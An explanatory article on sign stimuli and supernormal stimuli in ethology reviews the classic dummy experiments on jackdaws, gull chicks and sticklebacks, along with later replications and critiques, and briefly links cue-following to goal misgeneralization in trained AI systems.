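# Sign Stimuli and Supernormal Stimuli: Evolved Goals Tied to Perceptual Cues

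## What are sign stimuli and supernormal stimuli?

A sign stimulus is a feature, or a small set of features, that triggers an unlearned response in an animal, even when the thing that normally has those features is absent. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Both ideas come from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, which the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen developed from the 1930s onward. Their best-known examples are gull chicks that peck at marks on a bill, stickleback fish that attack red models, and birds that sit on fake eggs too large to be their own.

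Lorenz discovered a less famous case by accident. He kept free-flying tame jackdaws, small birds of the crow family, and had long known that they would attack him furiously if he gripped one in his hand. Lorenz (1937), in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, describes how they attacked him in the same way when he happened to be carrying a wet black bathing-suit. Further experiments showed that anything black, glistening and dangling triggered the attack, as long as a living creature was carrying it. The birds even attacked other jackdaws carrying nest material that fit this description. Jackdaws readily recognise individual members of their flock, so they were able to tell a jackdaw from a bathing-suit.

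The case has three parts. The cue is the perceptible feature that sets off or steers the response, here something black and shiny that dangles from whatever is carrying it. The target is the thing that was usually present with the cue in the species' past and made the response useful. In Lorenz's example, it is a live jackdaw in the grip of a predator. The response is the attack. Cue and target nearly always occur together in a jackdaw's ordinary life, so the birds appear to be defending their companions. Their response to a bathing-suit showed that the cue alone was enough to trigger an attack.

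### From Lorenz's birds to Tinbergen's models

Lorenz set out the general idea in 1935, in a 209-page German paper on the bird's *Kumpan*, or companion. *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* (Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, 2023) uses his letters to trace how he developed it. The 1935 paper's title and plan came from the physiologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Lorenz also relied heavily on the ornithologist Oskar Heinroth.

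Lorenz wanted to explain how a bird treats one companion consistently through a series of different acts. A person does this by knowing that it is the same individual each time, but Lorenz proposed that a bird can do it without that knowledge. Each act has its own trigger, and the acts add up to sensible treatment of the companion because the companion carries all the triggers. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) repeats one of his examples, the domestic hen. She runs to the rescue at once when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen, but she does not respond to a chick struggling in plain view under a glass dome.

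Lorenz and Tinbergen met in Leiden in November 1936, at a symposium on instinct. Lorenz was the theorist and Tinbergen the better experimenter. Tinbergen's 1948 paper partly defends his friend. The ornithologist A. L. Rand had complained that nobody had clearly demonstrated the social signals in Lorenz's theory, and Tinbergen answered with a review of experiments on birds, lizards, fish and cuttlefish. His book *The Study of Instinct* followed in 1951. Critics attacked its assumption of innateness and its implausible physiology, and Tinbergen largely conceded, according to Beer (2020) in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*. In 1973 the two men shared a Nobel Prize with Karl von Frisch, who had worked out the dance of the honeybee. By then researchers had long replaced most of the concepts of 1935, although Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen think the observations have held up well.

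### The vocabulary

Tinbergen chose the term "sign stimulus" for a feature that triggers an innate response. He wrote that an animal never responds innately to the whole situation "but only to a few parts of it"; the other parts may reach the sense organs and still make no difference. Male grayling butterflies, for example, chase passing females, and they chased his paper models equally readily whatever the colour, so for a long time Tinbergen believed that the species was colour-blind. Then he tested the same butterflies while they were looking for flowers, and they strongly preferred yellow and blue. They could see colour, but it played no part in triggering the chase. A sign stimulus is therefore specific to one response, and the same animal may use quite different features of the same object for its next act.

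"Releaser" is a narrower term than "sign stimulus". Lorenz kept it for structures and movements that evolved to send sign stimuli to members of the same species. Rand had taken it to mean whatever part of an object gives off the effective stimulus, and Tinbergen replied that "not everything that releases a response is a 'releaser'". The bathing-suit released an attack but was not a releaser. The glint of a minnow is not one either, although a pike will snap at a piece of tin that glints in the same way, because minnows did not evolve their shine for the benefit of pike. On Lorenz's account, the yellow corners of a young blue tit's mouth are a releaser, because the colour evolved along with the parents' tendency to put food where they see it. A sign stimulus is thus defined only by its current control of a response, whereas a releaser is also defined by its evolutionary history.

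Lorenz described the sign stimulus as a key and the animal's readiness to respond as a lock. He argued that the key should be simple, yet improbable enough that a chance object will seldom fit. A tick, for example, will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and has a temperature of about 37 degrees Celsius, and in the wild that combination almost always means a usable host. When the object is prey or nest material, evolution can only adapt the lock to features the object already has. When the object is a member of the same species, evolution can shape the key as well. Lorenz used this to explain why releasers are so often gaudy, since bright colours and rhythmic movements are simple and rarely occur by accident.

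Tinbergen used the term "innate releasing mechanism" for a mechanism in the nervous system that links one set of sign stimuli to one response. He inferred it from behaviour, reasoning that if every unlearned response has its own sign stimuli, each must also have its own central mechanism to pick them out. That inference is much weaker than the observations it was based on, and it drew a good deal of the later criticism. The idea was still productive. Ronacher (2019), in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, credits the ethological concepts of the 1930s with shaping decades of research on how the nervous systems of crickets and grasshoppers produce and recognise song.

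The response to a sign stimulus was called a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped sequence of movements, typical of a species, that was thought to run to its end once started. For example, a greylag goose rolling a stray egg back to her nest will keep drawing in her bill after someone takes the egg away. But "fixed" is too strong a word, since Lorenz himself wrote in 1937 that a weakly aroused animal may break off such a sequence at any point. According to *Rescheduling Behavioral Subunits of a Fixed Action Pattern by Genetic Manipulation* (2015), a study of how insects shed their old skin, the term has fallen into disuse because innate behaviour generally shows considerable plasticity. Skin-shedding is one of the few sequences rigid enough to fit the term.

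### Experiments with dummies

A dummy is a model that shows an animal some features of a natural object and leaves out others. The experimenter makes two dummies that differ in one feature, presents them under the same conditions, and counts the responses to each. If the counts differ reliably, the feature affects the response. In the most lopsided result in Tinbergen's review, the ornithologist David Lack found that a territory-holding robin would attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

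Most responses are less obliging, because several features work together. With the grayling, dark models drew more chases than white ones, fluttering models more than gliding ones, and near models more than distant ones. A white, gliding model could gain as much from a coat of dark paint as from a flutter. Tinbergen took from the ethologist Alfred Seitz the rule of heterogeneous summation, according to which the effects of separate features add up to the total response. He drew it as a column of contributions that has to reach a threshold:

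*i* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ ≥ *th*

Here *i* is the animal's internal motivation, each *e* is the contribution of one external feature, and *th* is the threshold. Take made-up numbers: a threshold of 10 and three features worth 3 each. An animal with a motivation of 5 reaches 14 when all the features are present and 11 when one is missing, so it responds both times. If its motivation is 3, the same omission takes the total from 12 to 9 and the response disappears. (The butterflies show that one feature can make up for another. That the effects literally add is a stronger claim.)

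If an animal still responds when a feature is missing, that does not prove the feature has no effect. Rand had seen song sparrows carry off their nestlings' droppings before the young displayed the ring of feathers around the vent, and concluded that the ring was not a releaser. Tinbergen replied with the example of a herring gull he had watched for several years, which lived successfully on one leg but did not show that a gull's second leg is useless. Experimenters can address the problem by using moderately motivated animals, or by removing the dummy's other attractive features until the response depends on the one being tested.

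One test can also distort the next, because an animal stays aroused for some minutes after responding to an effective dummy and will then respond more strongly to a poor one. Experimenters therefore have to allow rests between tests. Presenting two dummies side by side can distort the results even more. When Tinbergen and his colleagues put female graylings together with normal males and males without their scent organs, the females accepted both kinds equally often. When the two kinds were tested separately, the normal males did markedly better, though there were few of these tests. Tinbergen's explanation was that the scent raises a female's general readiness to mate without directing her to the male that produced it, so the scentless males had benefited from the normal males' scent.

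Tinbergen also insisted on comparing the best dummy with the live animal. If the live animal draws more responses, the dummy lacks something. Occasionally the dummy draws more, which makes it a supernormal stimulus. Male silver-washed fritillaries will choose a plain orange paper model over a receptive female with the normal markings. This is a stronger finding than the jackdaws' attack on the bathing-suit, which showed only that a substitute could work, because it means that the natural object does not draw the strongest response.

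We can't tell from these counts what the animal takes the object to be. The jackdaws may have mistaken the bathing-suit for a captured jackdaw, or they may tend to attack black dangling things in a creature's grip, with no thought of jackdaws. The number of attacks would be the same in either case. Tinbergen was usually careful about this distinction, but even he wrote that courting sticklebacks "mistook" overfed males for females, which is more than he could learn from his experiments with models.

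Herring gulls will sit on eggs of many colours, but they throw red objects out of the nest. Tinbergen gave a gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape, painted an intense red. The bird began to settle on it, broke off to peck at it, and began to settle again. Tinbergen knew from his other experiments that the shape was prompting the sitting and the colour was prompting the pecking. Asking whether the gull took the object for an egg fits this behaviour badly. The sitting suggests that it did, the pecking suggests that it didn't, and there may be no further fact about the gull that would answer the question.

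### How a response works and why it evolved

We can explain why jackdaws attack a person holding a bathing-suit by describing either the mechanism or its evolved function. The sight of something black and dangling in a creature's grip triggers the attack through certain events in the bird's nervous system. Natural selection favoured this response because jackdaws that attacked in such circumstances tended to drive off predators. Both explanations can be true at once, since an attack triggered by a cue can still be useful, even if the bird doesn't intend to rescue anything.

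Lorenz thought that confusing the survival value of an act with the animal's own purpose had done "much serious harm". He gave the example of a night heron sitting in a tree in early spring, which suddenly tugs at a twig, shakes it, and goes back to doing nothing. These are the first movements of nest-building and evolved for that function, but the heron builds no nest and seems quite satisfied. Lorenz concluded that the bird performs the movements for their own sake, because it finds them agreeable. The example supports his distinction between survival value and purpose, but the heron's behavior can't confirm his further guess that it feels pleasure.

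Beer recounts that in 1963 Tinbergen divided questions about behaviour more finely, into four kinds: what causes it, how it develops in the individual, what its adaptive function is, and how it evolved. He asked for equal attention to each. Experiments with dummies mainly address the first. They can show that a bird prefers an oversized egg without explaining why selection left the preference in place. Explaining why the preference survived would still not identify the nerve cells involved.

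People who study trained AI systems are interested in these animals because training, like natural selection, favours whatever works in the situations that arise. In those situations, a cue may always accompany the intended target. A trained network can then learn to follow the cue, and nobody will notice until the cue and the target appear separately. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. It is not obvious that a jackdaw attacking a bathing suit is an example.

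## What makes a gull chick peck?

A newly hatched gull relies on its parents for food. An adult returns to the nest, crouches with its neck stretched towards the ground and gives a long, falling call. The chick pecks at the adult's bill until the adult brings up a half-digested meal. A herring gull's bill is yellow, with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. The chick needs to peck at a parent with food, and the question is which of the parent's features prompt it to do so. The experiments support a more complicated answer than the one in Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, a figure in a biology textbook, which calls the red dot "the critical component".

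The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested the patch in 1937, in an experiment that Tinbergen later described in his review of social signals. Goethe showed newborn chicks two stuffed herring gull heads. One had a bill in its natural colours, and the other had its red patch painted over in the same yellow as the rest of the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest shortly after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the patch and 26 times at the head without it. Two chicks from an incubator, never fed by a parent, also preferred the patch. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles.

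Tinbergen thought this proved the effect of the patch "beyond doubt". The experiment used only four chicks, but a more interesting limit is that a red patch on a yellow bill adds contrast as well as redness. A chick that pecked at any dark spot on a pale bill would have produced the same counts. Tinbergen recognised this problem and suggested trying patches of other colours. He also suggested putting the patch at the base of the bill to find out whether it guides the pecks as well as triggering them.

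### The experiment Tinbergen didn't do

In 1947 Tinbergen acted on his own suggestion, with students doing most of the work. They showed chicks flat cardboard heads with yellow bills, varying the colour and position of the patch. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, a result Tinbergen published in 1948 in the Dutch magazine *De Levende Natuur*.

Most textbooks give a different account, and the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate worked out how it arose. Tinbergen had left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the sheets with what Tinbergen wrote about the experiment over the years, and published the discrepancies in a 2009 essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*.

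The trouble began with Tinbergen's schedule, in which he showed the red-patched head more often than any of the others. Chicks gradually stop responding to a model that they keep seeing. This is called habituation, and it can reverse a ranking. In a made-up example, chicks give the red patch 12 pecks at its first showing and the black patch 10, and each patch gets one peck fewer with every further showing. The red patch then averages 7.5 pecks over ten showings, while the black patch averages 9.5 over two, even though the chicks preferred the red patch at first.

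Tinbergen came to believe that something like this had happened, and he adjusted his figures in favour of red. The guess was reasonable, but he went on to describe an experiment he had never done, in which he had shown all the heads equally often. His account left out both the correction and the black patch's lead. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* in February 1955, Tinbergen (1955) cited his own 1948 article as evidence that newborn chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach, and did not mention black. He also quoted a letter from a ten-year-old listener to his radio talks, whose little sister had met a tame young gull on a walk along the coast. The gull had pecked hard at a red scab on her knee, but the incident offered no comparison with black.

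Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) compares these retellings to the game of telephone and sets them beside the Nobel committee's praise for Tinbergen's "comprehensive, careful and quite often ingenious experiments". EcoDevoEvo's *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a *Nature* news story likening the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary" every time Tinbergen told it.

Some of ten Cate's students then suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the original heads and first followed the original schedule, with extra showings of the red-patched head. That head again failed to rank first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately, as Tinbergen's explanation required. The researchers then showed every head equally often, as Tinbergen had claimed to do. This time the red-patched head ranked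 first, and the other heads kept the same order.

So Tinbergen's correction was about right. Given equal exposure, herring gull chicks peck more at a red patch than at patches of the other colours he tried. But they peck at the other patches too, and a few extra showings are enough to move red out of first place. Lorenz's picture of a lock that one key opens doesn't fit this very well, because the chicks respond to a range of patches, and how strongly they respond to each depends on what they have recently seen.

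Herring gull chicks prefer red to green even when there is no bill to peck at. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, put chicks one to three days old in a small arena with two glowing panels and recorded which one they approached. The chicks chose red over green in about three-quarters of 64 trials, and in about 60 per cent of trials in a second run. Changing the brightness of the red light hardly affected this preference. When the choice was between red and white, however, the chicks split almost exactly evenly.

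In similar tests, Thompson had found that chicks were also drawn to blue. This preference had no known use, and Delius and Thompson remarked that it might even harm chicks on a cliff above a blue sea. They suspected that natural selection had been unable to produce a perfectly fitted preference. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura*, found that chicks of the Arctic tern, a relative of gulls, favoured red, blue and silver. A gull chick's preference for red, which draws it to the parent's bill, may therefore be part of a broader set of colour preferences.

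### Pecking without the patch

Colour is only part of the cue. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a larger set of tests with cardboard heads, in which they also varied the shape of the bill and head. Herring gull chicks pecked just as much at a bill with a misshapen head, or with no head at all, but they pecked more at a bill that was unnaturally long and thin. They aimed at the red patch, the tip of the bill and the corner where the bill meets the head. They responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed end, which looked very little like a gull.

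Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, points out that Tinbergen and Perdeck took their chicks from the nest once they had dried after hatching. By then the chicks had seen their parents, and some may have been fed, so these experiments did not test instinct entirely free of experience.

Other gulls respond to a different mixture of features. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Jack Hailman tested laughing gulls, whose adults have no patch on the bill. He showed each chick one of three series of five cardboard models. The models appeared in random order, and he counted the chick's pecks at each one for a minute. The head made a large difference. A plain cardboard profile with a head and a bill drew 19.2 pecks a minute, compared with 7.1 for the bill alone and 1.1 for the head alone.

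Laughing gull chicks did not peck more at a long, thin bill. It drew 20.7 pecks, against 26.8 for the standard bill, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blunting the tip or shortening the bill cut the count to about 10. A detailed model of a laughing gull's head drew 23.3 pecks, and one of a herring gull's head drew only 5.9. The few pecks at the herring gull's head were aimed at its red patch as well as the tip of its bill, although laughing gull parents have no such patch. Hailman's chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly fledged, so some of them may have learned what their parents looked like.

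These counts also bear on heterogeneous summation, the rule that the effects of separate features add up. The bill and the head drew 8.2 pecks between them when Hailman showed them separately, less than half of the 19.2 that they drew together. At first sight that contradicts the rule. But the rule includes a threshold, and the threshold has to be overcome each time. Suppose that the number of pecks is whatever remains of the total after the threshold. If the bill is worth 18.1, the head is worth 12.1 and the chick has to overcome a threshold of 11, the bill alone gives 7.1, the head alone gives 1.1, and the two together give 19.2. (Three numbers picked to match three measurements will always match, so this is no evidence for the rule. It does show that raw counts like these can't refute it.)

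The lesser black-backed gull is a closer relative of the herring gull and has the same yellow bill with a red patch. Ross-Smith tested its chicks on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, between 2006 and 2008. Each chick stood in a round tub lined with plain green cloth. An experimenter held a model in front of it with the bill pointing down, swung the model gently, and counted pecks for 30 seconds, starting with the first peck. The chick then rested for about 20 minutes before the next model.

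Realism was unimportant. Twenty chicks averaged 17.29 pecks at a flat card head, 17.06 at the head of a dead gull and 14.41 at a painted cast. The differences were not significant, even though the paint on the card reflected light quite differently from a living bill. But heavier chicks, which were presumably older, pecked more at the real heads and less at the flat ones, perhaps because they had seen more of their parents.

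Altering the red patch had modest effects. The 38 chicks tested pecked an average of 18.45 times at a red dot with a red ring around it, 15.84 times at a small plain dot and 14.39 times at a faded one. Because gulls can see ultraviolet light, Ross-Smith also changed how much of it the patch reflected. Chicks pecked more at both altered heads than at an unaltered one on the first day, but not on the second. The experiment used only three heads, which may have been decaying, so this result may not be reliable.

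Ross-Smith tested whether the patch was necessary by showing nine incubator-hatched chicks a normal card head, a head without the patch, and heads on which the patch had moved to the corner of the mouth or changed places with the red markings there. None of these changes made a significant difference. A test of nine chicks can easily miss a moderate effect, but the estimated effect of removing the patch was almost exactly zero. The uncertainty was small enough to rule out an effect as large as that of the striped rod, which the same chicks strongly preferred to every head. The head without a patch still had red at the corner of its mouth, so the test did not remove all the red. Still, it is hard to call the patch the critical component for this species when the chicks pecked just as readily without it.

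### Adding up the features of a rod

Ross-Smith's version of the rod was a painted knitting needle 3 millimetres thick, with three white stripes near one end. In a separate test of 31 incubator-hatched chicks, it drew 21.74 pecks in 30 seconds, about 27 per cent more than the 17.13 for a normal card head. This result confirms that the rod is a supernormal stimulus for this species.

The rod is longer and thinner than a normal bill and, unlike the bill, is striped and red all over. To find out what each difference contributes, Ross-Smith ran two experiments with 22 chicks each. Each altered head had one of the rod's four features in the first experiment and three in the second. Both groups also saw the rod and, as the control, the normal head.

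| Feature | Pecks when added alone | Gain over control | Pecks when missing | Loss against rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.09 | 6.68 | 14.05 | 7.90 |
| Red bill | 13.94 | 3.53 | 17.64 | 4.31 |
| Extra length | 11.05 | 0.64 | 18.86 | 3.09 |
| Thinness | 10.50 | 0.09 | 22.27 | −0.32 |
| Sum of the four | | 10.94 | | 14.98 |
| Actual gap between rod and control | | 10.50 | | 1.86 |

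In the first experiment the control drew 10.41 pecks and the rod 20.91, a difference of 10.50. The four separate gains add up to 10.94, so simple addition predicts 21.35 pecks for the rod, within half a peck of the observed count. Ross-Smith took this as heterogeneous summation. Measuring gains over a control also avoids the problem with Hailman's raw counts, since the control is already well past the threshold.

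The agreement is closer than the data can support. Each comparison between two models had a standard error of about 1.4 pecks, and adding four gains measured against the same control raises the error of the total to four or five pecks. Only the gain from the stripes was significant individually. Adding the gains also assumes that removing the head doesn't reduce pecking, since the rod has no head. That is plausible if these chicks resemble Tinbergen and Perdeck's herring gulls, but it would be a poor assumption for laughing gulls.

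If the features' effects simply add, the losses from removing each of the four should sum to the gap between the rod and the control. In the second experiment the losses added up to 14.98, but the gap was 1.86. Ross-Smith's explanation is that a chick can peck only so fast, and a model with enough attractive features already brings it close to that limit, so adding or removing one feature makes little difference. This would explain why the long, striped, red bill of ordinary thickness drew 22.27 pecks, about as many as the rod.

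A ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though. The control has none of the four features, yet it drew 20.09 pecks in the second experiment, almost twice its count in the first. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of highly attractive models had raised these chicks' general level of pecking. Tinbergen warned about this carry-over between tests, and here it would have lasted through a 20-minute rest. The two experiments also used different chicks on different days. The other models' counts weren't all close to a ceiling, either. Leaving out the stripes lowered the count by nearly eight pecks, and the long, thin, red bill that remained drew significantly fewer pecks than the control. If the features' effects simply added up, with or without a ceiling, that bill should have drawn more.

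The order of importance is better supported than the arithmetic. Stripes had the largest effect in both experiments and red the second largest. When ten chicks could choose between two strips of red card, they pecked 16.3 times at the one with three white stripes 3 millimetres wide and 1.4 times at the plain one. Red, the colour of the patch on the herring gull's bill, therefore attracted chicks of this closely related species less than white stripes did, though neither species has white stripes on its bill.

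### Why a striped rod?

Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod exaggerates what a chick is ready to see at its first meal. The chick crouches under its parent and sees the bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and its red patch looks like a long, thin mark. Ross-Smith tested this by adding a flat picture of a gull's head from below to the experiment with 31 chicks. If the explanation were right, the picture should have drawn more pecks than the ordinary profile but fewer than the rod. It drew an average of 16.23 pecks, slightly fewer than the profile and far fewer than the rod.

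There were other reasons to doubt Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation. The view from below has no white stripes, which are the rod's strongest feature. Black-headed and ring-billed gulls have no red patch, but their chicks also respond supernormally to rods. Tinbergen and Perdeck also confined their explanation to the first feeding, whereas the rod's advantage over the profile grew during the chicks' first two days. However, one result suggests that the angle matters for aim. The chicks directed 10.9 per cent of their pecks away from the patch in the view from below, compared with 19.4 per cent on the profile, where the eye often distracted them.

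Another possibility is that the chicks took the rod for food. Young gulls get softer prey than adults usually eat, much of it worms and small fish. On Flat Holm it often includes ragworms, which are thin, reddish and segmented. A chick that recognised such prey at once would have an advantage over its siblings when a meal arrived. Ross-Smith found some support for this when she offered chicks a choice of food items, and they preferred those that shared the rod's stripes, redness or thinness. Michael Conover and Donald Miller had also concluded in 1981 that their chicks took rods for food. The chicks made peeping calls at model heads but were almost silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously, a difference the researchers could not have found by counting pecks alone.

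The number of stripes is the weak point in the comparison with worms. A worm has many segments, yet Ross-Smith's chicks did not consistently prefer a strip with stripes along its whole length to one with three stripes. Ross-Smith replies that parents often deliver food in a tangled heap where only a few segments are visible, so a chick may need to see only a few to recognise the food. That could be true, but Ross-Smith offered this explanation after the result was known.

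The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran proposed in 2004 that the rod's appeal has no function. He suggested that the rod happens to excite the chick's visual system strongly, and that natural selection never acted on this response because wild chicks don't encounter striped rods. Ross-Smith could not rule this out. The chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and generally favoured stripes 2 to 3 millimetres wide, which may mean that their vision is tuned to objects of about that size. But a visual system that evolved for finding worms could have the same tuning. Almost any result would fit the by-product account, so the failure to rule it out is weaker evidence than the food account's partial success. Both accounts could also be true, if chicks' vision evolved to detect worms and the rod excites it more than a worm does. Researchers have similar disputes about supernormal responses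 in other animals, including birds that prefer oversized eggs.

Ross-Smith argues that gulls never evolved white stripes, despite their effect on chicks, because a parent doesn't benefit from the hardest possible pecking. Pecking uses energy, and the chick has to turn from the bill to the food once it appears. In another of the experiments, an object held between the tips of a model bill drew pecks away from the patch, which is presumably how the switch normally happens. Such effective stripes might keep the chick pecking at the bill instead of the food. The red patch may also serve a purpose that white stripes could not, because its size and colour depend on an adult's diet and condition, and mates appear to respond to them. Ross-Smith counted pecks at the striped bills, not meals, so it is still a guess that a striped parent would feed its chicks less well.

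## Do sticklebacks attack anything red?

The three-spined stickleback is a small fish that lives in ponds, ditches and coastal waters. In spring the male takes over a territory, turns bluish-white on the back and bright red on the throat and belly, and builds a nest. He leads females to the nest and drives other males away. These rivals are also red, so textbooks present red as the cue for attack and a rival male as the target. Red is probably the most famous sign stimulus, but in some later experiments males bit a dummy without red more often than one with it.

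### What Tinbergen reported

Tinbergen and J. J. ter Pelkwijk published the first experiments in 1937, and Tinbergen summarised them, along with later ones, in his 1948 review of social signals. He used two series of models, each including dead sticklebacks and much cruder imitations. One series was red underneath, and the other had the silver and greenish-black colouring of females and of males outside the breeding season.

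In the main experiment, he put a model into an occupied territory for a fixed period. He did this in more than 20 territories, presenting the models in irregular order with rests in between. The owners attacked the red-bellied models "much more intensely" than the neutral ones. In a second experiment, he replaced the owner with a model. A neighbouring male normally invades an empty territory at once. The red models delayed the invasion appreciably, but the neutral ones had hardly any effect.

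Red therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments. It drew attacks from a male on his own territory and deterred a male trying to enter someone else's. Tinbergen stated this explicitly, so "sticklebacks attack anything red" misstates his view.

Posture mattered as well as colour. A threatening male stands almost vertically with his head down, turns his broad side to his rival and jerks his snout into the bottom. Models in this posture had more effect than horizontal ones, whether or not they were red. Tinbergen also tested posture with live fish, by returning a captured male to his own territory in a glass tube. The neighbour was much more intimidated when the tube was wide enough for the owner to threaten than when it kept him horizontal. The owner was red in both tubes, so his colour can't explain the difference. Tinbergen could also get a male to fight a model by holding it head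 down, and to lead the same model to his nest by holding it head up.

He also tested one male that had grown up alone and built a nest without ever meeting another stickleback. It responded to the red belly and the threat posture as other males did. This suggests that a male doesn't need to learn from rivals what a rival looks like, although it is a result from a single fish. (The fish may also have seen its own reflection. Tinbergen's paper includes a photograph of a male threatening a mirror.)

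The summary includes no counts of attacks, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how much the males varied. It also compares red with only one alternative. In the same paper, Tinbergen discussed experiments on lizards whose males have blue throats, and said he would like to know how the lizards responded to other colours. The same question applies to his sticklebacks, because a bright blue or black belly might have drawn as many attacks as a red one simply by being conspicuous.

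Gerard Baerends, whom the biographical entry *Baerends, Gerard Pieter* describes as "arguably the most influential pupil" of Tinbergen, also had reservations. In his 1976 lecture *The Significance of Colour Patterns in Fish*, he called the technique of the early stickleback experiments "not very sophisticated". The experimenters had moved the models by hand in only a roughly standardised way and had not measured the responses to later standards. Moving the models by hand is a particular worry because movement affects the response. Someone who expects the red model to draw attacks may unintentionally move it a little more like a rival.

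### The robin's red breast

Tinbergen found "surprising parallels" to the sticklebacks in Lack's 1943 experiments, in which robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a stuffed young bird. The tuft had no head, wings, legs or tail, so overall likeness to a robin can't explain why the robins attacked it and not the stuffed bird.

It is less clear that red was necessary. The stuffed bird lacked red, but it also had a juvenile's spotted brown breast, and adults may not attack birds with that pattern. A stuffed adult with its breast dyed a colour that no robin has would be a better test. The neutral stickleback models have the same weakness, because their silver bellies are the colour of a female's. A male might attack them less because they lack a rival's red belly, or because they are the colour of a possible mate.

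The two species also use red differently. Male and female robins both have red breasts, so a robin can't tell an intruder's sex from the colour. In most stickleback populations, only the males have red throats and bellies. Females follow red models as well, but Tinbergen could not get a female to follow a neutral model.

### The mail van

The best-known evidence that sticklebacks attack anything red is a story about a postal van. In the version in Psych Web's online psychology textbook, *Classic Ethology*, students in Tinbergen's laboratory noticed that all the sticklebacks were attacking the sides of their tanks near a window. A red postal van was standing across the street. According to the textbook, the small patch of red visible through the window was enough to set off the attacks.

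This is an anecdote, and Tinbergen's 1948 summary of the stickleback experiments doesn't mention it. The story includes no count of the fish that responded and no comparison with vehicles of other colours. The fish may have responded to the van's size or movement rather than its colour. A fair test would have been to drive a green van of the same size past the same window at the same speed. The fact that many fish responded at once adds little, because they all saw the same van and something other than its colour could have disturbed them all.

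Lorenz's bathing-suit story began in much the same way, but he went on to try other black and dangling objects. The van is a good reason to do a similar experiment. Even if its colour did set off the attacks, that would only show that a red object can provoke males without looking like a fish. It would not show that red objects draw more attacks than other objects, or that males attack red objects wherever they meet them.

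Popular accounts also simplified the experiments. Time magazine, reporting on Tinbergen's 1948 article, told readers that often all a fish sees of another is "a single characteristic". But an animal can see a feature without using it in a particular response, as the graylings' colour vision showed. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition*, a 2025 study, found that sticklebacks can tell each other apart by their faces.

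JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, teaches that a model without a red underside "does not trigger an attack". Tinbergen's main result was that males attacked such models less intensely, although he didn't clearly distinguish a weaker attack from no attack when he wrote that realistic models without red had "little or no" effect.

### Males that preferred to bite the plain dummy

Later experimenters had trouble repeating the result. In *Waning of the aggressive response to male models in the three-spined stickleback*, Herz, Peeke and Wyers (1969) showed territorial males crude wooden models that differed only in how much red they had on the front of the underside. They presented each model for two minutes a day over 12 days. Biting started high and then declined, much as gull chicks lose interest in a head they keep seeing. The amount of red had no significant effect on the males'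 aggression, so the experiment did not support the idea that more red provokes more attacks. However, the totals included so many days of weak biting that they could have hidden an early preference for red.

The more direct challenge came from the ethologist W. J. Rowland. In *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression* (1982), he reported presenting males with a dummy with a red underside and one without, inside the males' own territories, where red should provoke attack. Overall, the males tended to bite the dummy without red more.

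Rowland presented the dummies both side by side and one after the other. Each method has a weakness that Tinbergen had warned about, but males bit the plain dummy more with both, so neither weakness is likely to explain the result. Rowland also tested males before and after they acquired eggs in their nests. They attacked more once they had eggs, but their preference for the plain dummy seemed unchanged.

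Researchers from Tinbergen's own school soon joined the reassessment. In 1985 Rowland and Piet Sevenster published a paper that re-examined and extended the classic stickleback experiments. Sevenster had started his career as Tinbergen's assistant and, according to Universiteit Leiden's *In Memoriam* (2014), spent his working life trying to understand the behaviour of this one species. That year Baerends also published a paper on whether the dummy experiments supported the innate releasing mechanism at all.

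Baerends had already discussed a similar puzzle in 1976, in the jewel fish, an African cichlid in which both sexes turn red to breed. Rowland had offered males red dummies and greyish-green ones. The males courted the red dummies much more, but mostly attacked the green ones. Some males seemed to be inhibited from attacking red, while others attacked it more than green. Males that had been courting red dummies could switch to attacking the same dummies after being allowed to spawn with a female, so the change must have been in the fish.

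### Why would red reduce biting?

Rowland proposed that a male's red colour indicates his social and physiological condition and can intimidate rivals as well as provoke them. This fits Tinbergen's second experiment, in which red models kept neighbours out of an empty territory. If red indicates a male's condition, females also have a reason to prefer red males.

There is good evidence that redder males are more formidable. *Variation in female aggression in 2 three-spined stickleback populations* (Yong, Lee and McKinnon, 2018) cites several studies in which redder males were more aggressive towards a standard dummy or a confined fish, and others in which they tended to dominate their opponents. These studies show how red males behave, whereas the experiments with red dummies test how other males respond to red. A rival may back down because his opponent is red or because his opponent is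 attacking him.

An experimenter can separate the two by using dummies, changing a dummy's colour while keeping its behaviour the same. *Wasteful carotenoid coloration and its effects on territorial behavior*, a study of another cichlid, used dummies for this reason. The researchers also checked that the fish directed the same displays and charges at the dummies as they would at live competitors.

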